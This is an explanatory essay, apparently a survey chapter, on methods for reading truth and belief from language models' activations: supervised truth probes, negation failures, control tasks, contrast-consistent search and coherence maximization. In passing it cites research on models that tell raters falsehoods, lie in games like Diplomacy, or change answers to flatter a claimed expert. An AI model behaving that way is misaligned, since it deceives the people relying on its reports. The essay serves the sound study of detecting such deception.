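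Finally, the researchers test the probe, preferably on a subject that the training set left out. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y"). In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. It's hard to see how a probe could do this by learning about numbers.

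### The negation test

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They ran the statements through OPT-6.7B, an early Meta model, and trained probes on five of the subjects and tested them on the sixth. The probes did fairly well each time on the subject they hadn't been trained on, which suggests they had found something general.

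Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and 10,000 extra statements about capitals, and got similar results. They then negated some of the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after wider training |
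|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

The probes performed worse than chance. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes performed only slightly better than chance. They concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth.

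An accuracy of 0.373 is still informative, because reversing the probe's verdicts would make 62.7% of them correct. The probe picked up a signal but read it backwards. Marks and Tegmark suggest a feature that would behave like this, which they call "close association". Paris and France are closely associated, so a probe that reads association will give high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", though only the first is true. Tracking association helps language models predict words. Given "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability of coming next than any other country.

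If researchers used a probe with this fault to measure knowledge, the model would count as knowing both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. The cloze test led to the same kind of contradiction about whether birds can fly.

### Two directions instead of one

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation that preserves the idea of a truth direction. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. One is general and works for many kinds of statement. The other depends on polarity (whether the statement contains a negation) and reverses for negated statements.

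A small example shows how this produces the negation failure. Let the first number be a statement's position along the general direction and the second its position along the polarity-dependent one:

- true, without "not": (1, 2)
- false, without "not": (−1, −2)
- true, with "not": (1, −2)
- false, with "not": (−1, 2)

A probe trained only on statements without "not" will use the direction (1, 2), which best separates the true ones from the false ones. It then gives the true negated statement a score of 1 − 4 = −3 and the false one a score of −1 + 4 = 3, so it misclassifies both. A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four statements correctly, but researchers have to train on statements with and without "not" to find it.

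Vicidomini measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed one. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

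Levinstein and Herrmann's wider training helped little, even though a good direction seems to exist, probably because their 550 negated statements made up only about 3% of the training set. A probe could therefore do well in training while getting negation wrong. The classifier of Bürger and colleagues explicitly accounts for polarity. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure as fitting a truth direction using the truth labels and a polarity direction using a second set of labels, then training a small classifier on a statement's positions along the two. A summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on 52 more realistic scenarios in which the model itself produced the falsehoods, but Bürger and colleagues' conference abstract puts the second figure at 82%.

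Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and argue that the two-dimensional picture holds only for a transitional range of layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the polarity-dependent direction weakened. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on simple facts about cities separated true statements of that kind from false ones almost perfectly. When the statements were negated, the same probe ranked false ones above true ones almost every time from layer 4 to layer 10, but ranked them correctly in the middle layers.

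This fits the idea that a model computes association first and truth afterwards. But it doesn't fully explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed three of the last nine layers of their model, where the general direction should have been stronger. They also used an older model, LLaMA 30b, and nonlinear probes. Either could have contributed to the difference, and nobody seems to have tested their effects separately.

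### How far truth directions reach

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder to check, but still used only arithmetic and facts about cities. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Statements | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, plain or negated | "The city of Paris is in France." | nearly perfect by the middle layers |
| Two facts joined | "…Paris is in France and … Dortmund is in Germany." | nearly perfect by the middle layers |
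| Counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | nearly perfect by the middle layers |
| Counting over five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | AUROC 0.82; 0.57 for a probe trained on two cities |
| One arithmetic operation | "37 + 15 = 52." | readable, but only in later layers |
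| Three arithmetic operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." | below 0.65 for a probe trained on two operations |

Truth directions work well when the model has to recall a fact and poorly when it has to keep track of intermediate results. They already work poorly on lists of three cities, where the model has to count. With two cities, it can compare two facts instead.

Some of these probes may have failed because the model didn't know whether the statement was true. A small model that processes "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" once, with no room to work it out, may not have computed the answer, just as a person who glances at the equation may not know whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine what the models would have answered, so their results don't rule this out. In the counting task with five cities, however, a probe trained on the same task reached 0.82, so the activations did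 contain a good deal of information about the truth, and the probe trained on two cities was using the wrong direction to read it.

Vicidomini has more direct evidence that the signal follows what a model has learned. On 45 pairs of common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could complete correctly, a single direction scored 0.938. On more obscure facts, of which the model completed only 32% correctly, the same method scored 0.792 and a full linear probe scored 0.854. Truth is harder to read from the activations where the model knows less, though the probe still recovers more than the model's completions show.

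The direction a probe finds can also depend on whether the prompt asks the model to judge the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions in the two cases were almost at right angles, and in some layers a probe trained on bare statements did much worse on those that followed the question. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions, so the change seems to come from asking for a judgement rather than from the wording. With an instruction, a probe trained on two-operation sums also reached an AUROC of 0.96 on facts about cities, which it had handled poorly without one. Perhaps a model represents the same information differently when it is assessing a sentence than when it is merely reading it.

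*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes perform worse after superficial changes to the input in several model families, even for models that usually answer the questions correctly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that negation and a change of dataset made probes fail on medical questions, but a change of register, such as the formality of the language, left the truth direction mostly intact.

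*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. It used statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on facts about boiling water could also classify "Frodo carried the Ring" as true.

The same probes failed almost completely on two other datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model had answered a science question, then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, true and false statements followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The probes barely separated the statements in this second dataset, whereas a probe that tracked truth regardless of context would have separated them very well, with an AUROC near 1 or near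 0.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones, and that training on one subject fails to find the general ones. This explains many conflicting results, but a direction can work on every dataset even if the model has no general notion of truth. Suppose a model records definitional truth in one entry of its activations and ethical truth in another, with no connection between them. A probe that adds the two entries will classify both kinds of statement correctly. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may be combinations like this, and they warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception. A better test would be to try the probe on a kind of truth left out of the joint training.

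Ying and colleagues also cast doubt on a popular argument that models have many separate notions of truth because the truth directions for different tasks lie nearly at right angles. Most of the thousands of dimensions in the activation space hardly vary from one statement to another, so two directions can differ greatly in those dimensions and still rank the statements the same way. When the researchers gave more weight to the dimensions that vary, the similarity between two directions predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary measure). For example, Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for general science and school biology in Qwen2.5-1.5B were nearly at right angles, yet the science direction improved the choice of answers in biology by 20 points.

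*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why a model trained to predict text would develop a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text will predict what follows better. In a one-layer model trained on artificial text with this pattern, the network first memorized individual facts and only much later separated true from false statements along a direction. If large models learn in the same way, the direction may mark statements that resemble those in reliable text, and a mistake that careful writers often repeat would be classified as true.

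### When the probe does the work

A powerful enough probe may learn the task from the labels and use the activations only as a way of identifying the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Such tags have nothing to do with language, and a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They define

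selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was hardly better at the real task but far better at memorizing random tags, so its high score is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on real parts of speech.

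Azaria and Mitchell's probes had three hidden layers, the largest with 256 units, so the worry applies to them. Testing on a subject the probe wasn't trained on answers much of it, because memorizing which companies have headquarters in Canada doesn't help a probe judge statements about animals. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports another check, a baseline that tries to predict truth from the wording of the statements, without any language model. On most of the usual truth datasets, this baseline does little better than chance.

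Comparisons of numbers are an exception. If the activations record the sizes of x and y, even a linear probe can work out whether "x is larger than y" is true by subtracting one from the other. The probe would then be making the judgement itself, using numbers from the model. Such a probe should get "x is smaller than y" backwards, and in LLaMA-2-13B one trained on "larger" was right about "smaller" only 7% of the time. The wording baseline, which uses no model, was right 0% of the time, presumably because it had also learned which numbers are large. In LLaMA-2-70B the probe reached 55%, so it no longer relied on subtraction alone, but it was barely better than guessing. Training on "larger" and "smaller" together removes this shortcut, which makes the success of Marks and Tegmark's jointly trained probes on Spanish words more convincing.

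*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe itself. The activations already contain the identity of the word, which is most of what the task requires. The paper tested a method that uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

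Researchers now adapt the controls to the shortcuts they suspect a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might do well by recognizing position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

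Control tasks can show that a probe has learned more than arbitrary labels, but not which property it detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore overstates what high selectivity shows when it says that it indicates the activations encode the target property. A probe that detects only whether a sentence's terms are closely associated would easily score higher on the real labels than on random ones, yet still get every negated sentence wrong.

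### Properties that travel with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might have found instead of truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed, easy to verify online, socially acceptable to assert, or written in the style of Wikipedia. On a dataset of simple, well-known facts, a probe for any of these would do about as well as a probe for truth.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case in which a model's instructions prescribe the true answer in every training example. A probe trained on these examples cannot distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one, and testing it will reveal this problem only if the instructions prescribe a false answer in some of the test examples.

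The natural reply to the objection is to construct such cases, which is often possible. Marks and Tegmark did this for probability. In their dataset of city facts, true statements were more probable text than false ones (a correlation of 0.85), while in the negated version they were less probable (−0.63). They trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely text, then used it to tell true statements from false ones. It did well on some datasets where truth and probability were positively correlated, and worse than chance on some where the correlation was negative. Their truth probes must therefore rely on something besides probability.

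It is harder to rule out that a truth probe tracks what is commonly believed, and Marks and Tegmark admit that their uncontroversial statements can't separate this from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines statements that people of a past era believed but that we now know are false. A probe that separates these from statements that were false even by the standards of the era has a direction almost at right angles to the truth probe's. That suggests that "believed then" and "true" are different signals in the model, although right angles are weaker evidence than they seem, for the reason Ying and colleagues give. The result also doesn't rule out that the truth probe tracks what experts believe today.

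No labelled dataset can fully separate "true" from "true as far as the labellers can tell". Any finite set of examples fits more than one concept, and we still say that an image classifier recognizes cows even though its training photographs also fit some stranger category. But with images, more examples can correct a specific confusion. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass and sand behind them, which could be fixed by adding photographs of cows on sand. The corresponding fix isn't always available for truth, because a true statement that nobody has verified can't be used to train or test a probe until someone is in a position to label it true.

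This hardly matters for ordinary facts, since the two properties agree. It matters for statements whose truth people don't know, where a truth probe would be most useful. The case for trusting the probe on those statements depends on how many other properties it might be detecting researchers have already ruled out, and on whether truth is simpler for the model to represent than the remaining candidates.

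Even if they eliminated every rival, a successful probe would show only that information about truth is present and easy to read, as with Gemma and the Volvo B58. It would not show that the model uses this information, let alone that it judges the statement true. In the four-statement example, logistic regression reads truth perfectly from x − y, but the model doesn't have to compute x − y at all. Something like this may happen in real models. When Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model along their general truth direction, its preference for correct answers fell slightly.

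## Belief as consistency between a statement and its negation

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a method that needs no labels, because researchers can't label statements whose truth nobody knows. They also worried that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that one trained to please human raters may give false answers the raters can't detect. In both cases, the model's activations might still contain the right answer. Burns and colleagues imagine a system trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each other. Its messages would be a poor guide to what it has worked out, but its activations might be a better one.

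Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses a rule of logic instead of labels. A clear-cut yes-or-no question has exactly one correct answer, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should sum to 1. CCS looks for a signal in the model's activations that follows this rule. Under the consistency definition, that signal shows what the model believes. The belief doesn't have to be true, though Burns and colleagues also use the word "knowledge."

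### How contrast-consistent search works

The researchers first turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both texts through the model and record the last token's activations for each. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, they average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each one, then do the same for the "No" texts.

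Suppose one entry in the activations depends strongly on the last word and weakly on truth. For a question whose answer is yes, it is 7 in the "Yes" text and −7 in the "No" text. For a question whose answer is no, it is 5 and −5. The averages are 6 for "Yes" and −6 for "No". Subtracting these averages leaves 1 and −1 for the first question and −1 and 1 for the second, so the entry is now positive for true texts and negative for false ones.

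A linear probe of the usual kind then gives each "Yes" text an output p⁺ and each "No" text an output p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two outputs sum to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term rewards confidence by penalizing the smaller output unless it is close to zero.

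| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that these outputs can't be the model's credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.4 in its negation. A probe that reported these numbers would have a loss of 0.16, while one that reported 0.99 and 0.01 would have almost none. Training pushes the probe towards the extremes however unsure the model is, so at best the outputs show which answer the model favors. Other scoring rules reward accurate credences, but they compare each credence with the truth, which requires labels.

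To answer a question, Burns and colleagues averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checked whether the result was above 0.5. But swapping the two outputs in every pair leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". They tried both readings on the test data and reported the more accurate one. Choosing between the readings this way requires labels, and it means the reported accuracy of a CCS probe can't be below 50%.

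### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the ending of a story, and answering a question about a passage. The averages below leave out one model, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Needs labels for training? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | no | 62.8% |
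| The model's own answers, with the cut-off moved so that half fall on each side | no | 67.2% |
| CCS | no | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression on the same activations | yes | 83.7% |

The accuracy of CCS varied widely between models. It reached 82.1% in UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, but only 61.7% in GPT-J, the only one of the six built like today's chat models. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so CCS seems to find something common to different tasks.

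Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This lowered UnifiedQA's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have known some correct answers that it didn't give. But the unfamiliar format may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy more than the wrong answers did, since starting with correct answers affected the models in much the same way. The result also depended on where the researchers read the activations. When they used the part of the network that produces the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

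### Finding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS on statements like those in their negation test, which supervised probes had failed. Each contrast pair consisted of a simple statement about science or companies and its negation, and the activations came from LLaMA 30b.

| Layer (of 60) | Loss | Accuracy | Average output without "not" | Average output with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
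| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

These probes had a loss well below 0.25, which is what a probe would score by giving 0.5 to every statement, but their accuracy was hardly better than guessing. At layers 60 and 56, the probes had learned to tell which statements contained a negation. Exactly one statement in each pair does, so a probe that detects negation is both consistent and confident. At layer 52, they had learned some other feature that tracked truth no better.

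Normalization should have prevented this, but subtracting each group's average removes only the difference between the two averages. The probes in the table were small neural networks, which can also use differences in how the activations vary within each group. A linear probe would be less able to use those differences. Levinstein and Herrmann say they tried various methods without getting above 57%, and they accept that a better normalization might fix this particular fault.

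CCS can work well on simple facts. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025), linear CCS probes on Llama-2-7b were about 99% accurate on facts about cities and on translations from Spanish, but only 54% accurate on a dataset about whether one passage follows from another.

Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with only one of the two terms in the loss, on five datasets where CCS worked well. Accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. The consistency term's small contribution is a problem for a definition of belief as consistency. Their explanation for the gap is that a direction in which the activations hardly vary gives outputs near 0.5 for everything, which is consistent but uninformative. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary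 a lot. In well-built contrast pairs, truth is one of the main things that still varies.

An earlier result supports this explanation. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation and doesn't use consistency. PCA on the differences between the two texts in each pair averaged 70.1%, only about a point below CCS.

### Why consistency cannot isolate truth

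Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no improvement in training would solve the underlying problem. Let x be any sentence and P any property a sentence can have, such as being commonly believed.

1. For any claim A, the probability of A and the probability of not-A sum to 1.
2. Let A be the claim that x is true and has P.
3. Then not-A is the claim that x is false or lacks P.
4. The probabilities of these two claims therefore sum to 1, whatever P is.

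"True and commonly believed" satisfies the rule for negation just as "true" does, so a method that checks only this rule can't distinguish the two.

However, this proof doesn't show that every property can pass the test CCS uses. CCS gives the probe a sentence and its *negation*, and requires the two outputs to sum to 1. If few people believe a truth, a probe for "true and commonly believed" would give it about 0, and would also give its negation about 0 because the negation is false. The outputs would sum to about 0, and the loss would be high. This property therefore passes only if every truth in the data is commonly believed. Datasets of simple facts usually meet that condition, so the objection still applies to them.

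Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, close the gap with a theorem about the CCS loss itself. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the others, and consider a probe with

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

A probe could answer "yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to all the rest. Its outputs would be 1 and 0 for a question that mentions an animal, and 0 and 1 for any other question. In both cases the outputs sum to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is 0, which is the lowest any probe can have.

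A second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. For any probe and any set of questions, one can replace each output p on those questions with 1 − p. For example, outputs of 0.9 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is still 0.1 away from 1, so the consistency term is the same. The confidence term is also the same if it treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0, a small correction that Farquhar and colleagues make to the original loss. By choosing which questions to change, one can therefore turn any probe into one that gives any set of answers, with no change in the loss.

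The theorems show only that such probes exist. Training may not find them, and a linear probe may be unable to compute them from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the result depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to prompts, mainly those given to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, each prompt contained a film review, a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative, and then the word "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%. The 50 CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, but many instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy, while others did not. PCA also picked out the added word.

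A probe that detected only "Banana" would give the same output for both texts in a pair, which the consistency term penalizes. The successful probes must therefore have used a signal that combined the added word with the answer. It is surprising that a model would compute such a signal, and more surprising that the signal would be prominent.

In a more realistic version, the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes predicted it.

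A defender of CCS could reply that a probe tracking truth might also have followed Alice in this experiment. The prompt said that everyone agrees with Alice and always copies her answers, and it ended "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". Taken literally, that last sentence is about what the speaker thinks, and a speaker who always copies Alice would think what she thinks. The same reply works for a third experiment, where the final sentence was about what "Alice says". In that experiment, Alice deliberately gave wrong answers about companies, and almost half of the CCS probes followed her. But the reply doesn't explain the results with bananas and sheds, which have nothing to do with whether any of the sentences is true.

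### Adding more logic

Burns and colleagues suggested adding further consistency conditions, which do rule out some incorrect probes. For example, a probe that gives 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one is perfectly consistent under negation, so CCS can't tell which of its outputs means "true". But this probe breaks the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. It gives "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" 1, because that statement is false, and gives "Paris is in France" 0. Burns and colleagues note that conjunctions could in principle settle which outputs mean "true" without any labels.

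Logical consistency alone can't determine which statements are true. Suppose three statements are logically independent, so the truth of one implies nothing about the others. There are eight ways to label them true or false, and all eight are consistent. With n independent statements there are 2ⁿ consistent labellings, of which one is correct. Adding compound statements such as "A and B" doesn't reduce the number, because the labels of the simple statements determine those of the compounds.

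Most of these labellings are arbitrary, and a model is unlikely to represent them. Farquhar and colleagues worry more about those that match somebody's beliefs. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people think. If those beliefs are reasonably consistent, a signal for them will pass the logical tests about as well as a signal for truth.

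### Relying on truth to stand out

Another reply is that truth may be the consistent feature that stands out most. CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, which suggests that its direction is easy to find. Collin Burns has also argued that a model probably contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few.

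If a distracting feature stands out more, researchers can try to remove it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the contrast pairs into clusters by their activations and normalizing each cluster separately. If the texts with "Banana" form one cluster and those with "Shed" another, subtracting each cluster's average should remove the difference between the two clusters.

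Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several other methods on data where truth doesn't stand out. One dataset contained solutions to school mathematics problems, half of them correct. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Accuracy seems to fall further when the added feature stands out more to the model.

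Another dataset contained fact-checked political statements, chosen so that correctness was unrelated to left or right leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. The exception was a method that combined many PCA probes, and it did not do well on everything else. Canavan and colleagues also tried the clustering method on some of their data and say that it didn't change their conclusions.

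They then mixed the mathematics with political claims that have no agreed answer. A good measure of belief should give these claims middling scores, but the methods scored them about as confidently as the mathematics. This is expected for CCS, because its loss rewards confidence about every pair, including pairs about which the model has no belief.

### Predicting each label from the others

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept that many features satisfy simple logical rules, and add a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It uses output probabilities instead of activations. A set of labels gets the score

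U = α · Σ log P(label of item i | all the other items and labels) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the weight of predictability against logic. The method starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

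- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the test.

To be logically consistent, the labels must mark exactly one claim in each of the two comparisons as true, which leaves four possible labellings. One counts both honesty and cheating as more harmless, and another counts both lying and correct code as more harmless. Predictability counts against these two because their labels don't fit a single idea. The other two labellings each fit a single idea, but one of them wrongly counts lying and cheating as more harmless. The model's existing understanding of the word "harmless" favors the correct one.

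The researchers retrained the model on ICM's labels and compared its accuracy with that of a model trained on supplied labels. The supplied labels came from an answer key for the first two tasks in the table and from human annotators for the third.

| Task | ICM | Supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
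| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

CCS trains only a small probe and doesn't change the model, so comparing it with ICM isn't entirely fair, but the results are still impressive. ICM also reached about 80% accuracy at telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for human judges. Cases like this motivated Burns and colleagues, because the model can do something that its human supervisors can't label well.

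The logical part of ICM's score again matters less than one might expect. Without it, ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always gave every item the same label, a trivial solution that makes each label easy to predict from the others. The logical part mainly prevents this solution, much as the confidence term was supposed to do in CCS.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, cast doubt on how much these results show. They found that much simpler methods performed nearly as well as training on correct labels. For Alpaca and the mathematics problems, it was nearly enough to take the model's first answers, correct the contradictions and retrain on the result. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell sharply to about 46%. Someone using the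 method on a new problem would have no correct labels to check against, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

They also found that information from the answer key may have leaked into the TruthfulQA result. As they describe it, the consistency rule required two answers to have the same label if their labels matched in the key, and different labels if they differed. For one question, about the largest European city that isn't a seat of government, the key marks a whole group of conflicting answers as false. Under the rule, these answers must be all true or all false, and since they conflict, they must all be false. The leak probably explains only part of the result, because removing the rule weakened it only moderately.

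Wen and colleagues describe a more basic limit: ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. When they built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such methods may fail where people hold consistent and prominent beliefs that are wrong. Canavan and colleagues tested a faster method instead of ICM, which is slow. Their method repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples, and it also failed on most of their harder data.

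Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer how people in a given country, or supporters of a given American party, would answer survey questions. They then put ICM's labels in a prompt as examples and had the model predict the group's answers to new questions. The model was right 71.7% of the time for countries and 81.9% for parties, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% when the examples came from real surveys. With labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, the model's accuracy fell by about eight points in both cases.

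They aimed to represent different values and don't discuss truth, but their results match what Farquhar and colleagues predicted. The same search finds a coherent set of answers for Democrats and another for Republicans, and where the two sets contradict each other, at most one can be right. The prompt determines which set the search finds. If the prompt is about what is true, the search will find whatever the model associates with the word "true", which could be the facts or claims that are common in reliable-looking texts.

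### Coherent stories that are false

The coherence theory of truth, which says a belief is true if it fits into a coherent system of beliefs, faces a similar problem. Bertrand Russell objected in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that there may be more than one such system. A novelist with enough imagination could invent a past for the world that fits everything we now observe but never happened. The theory would count this invented past as true along with the real one. The 2ⁿ labellings are a small version of this problem, since each is complete and consistent.

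The comparison isn't exact, because CCS uses coherence to find beliefs, not to define truth. Beliefs can be false, so a probe that picked out a coherent but false story might still have found what the model believes. But a model may contain several coherent stories, including Alice's, and coherence doesn't show which of them, if any, the model believes.

Coherence has more defenders as a theory of justification, which holds that a belief is justified if it fits well with the person's other beliefs. This theory also faces Russell's objection, since a good novel is coherent but gives nobody a reason to believe it. Laurence BonJour answered in 1985 that the system must also give weight to observations, which arise without our choosing them. The world then has some influence on which coherent system we end up with.

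In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of ICM and related methods in which the model's original training plays a similar part. They argue that these methods can improve accuracy without labels because the supervision is already in the pretrained model. They prove that, among a broad family of methods that favor simple sets of answers, the best guarantee of accuracy comes from measuring simplicity with the probabilities that best match the source of the correct answers. A pretrained model provides the best practical approximation to these probabilities. Coherence therefore favors true answers only to the extent that the model's probabilities already do.

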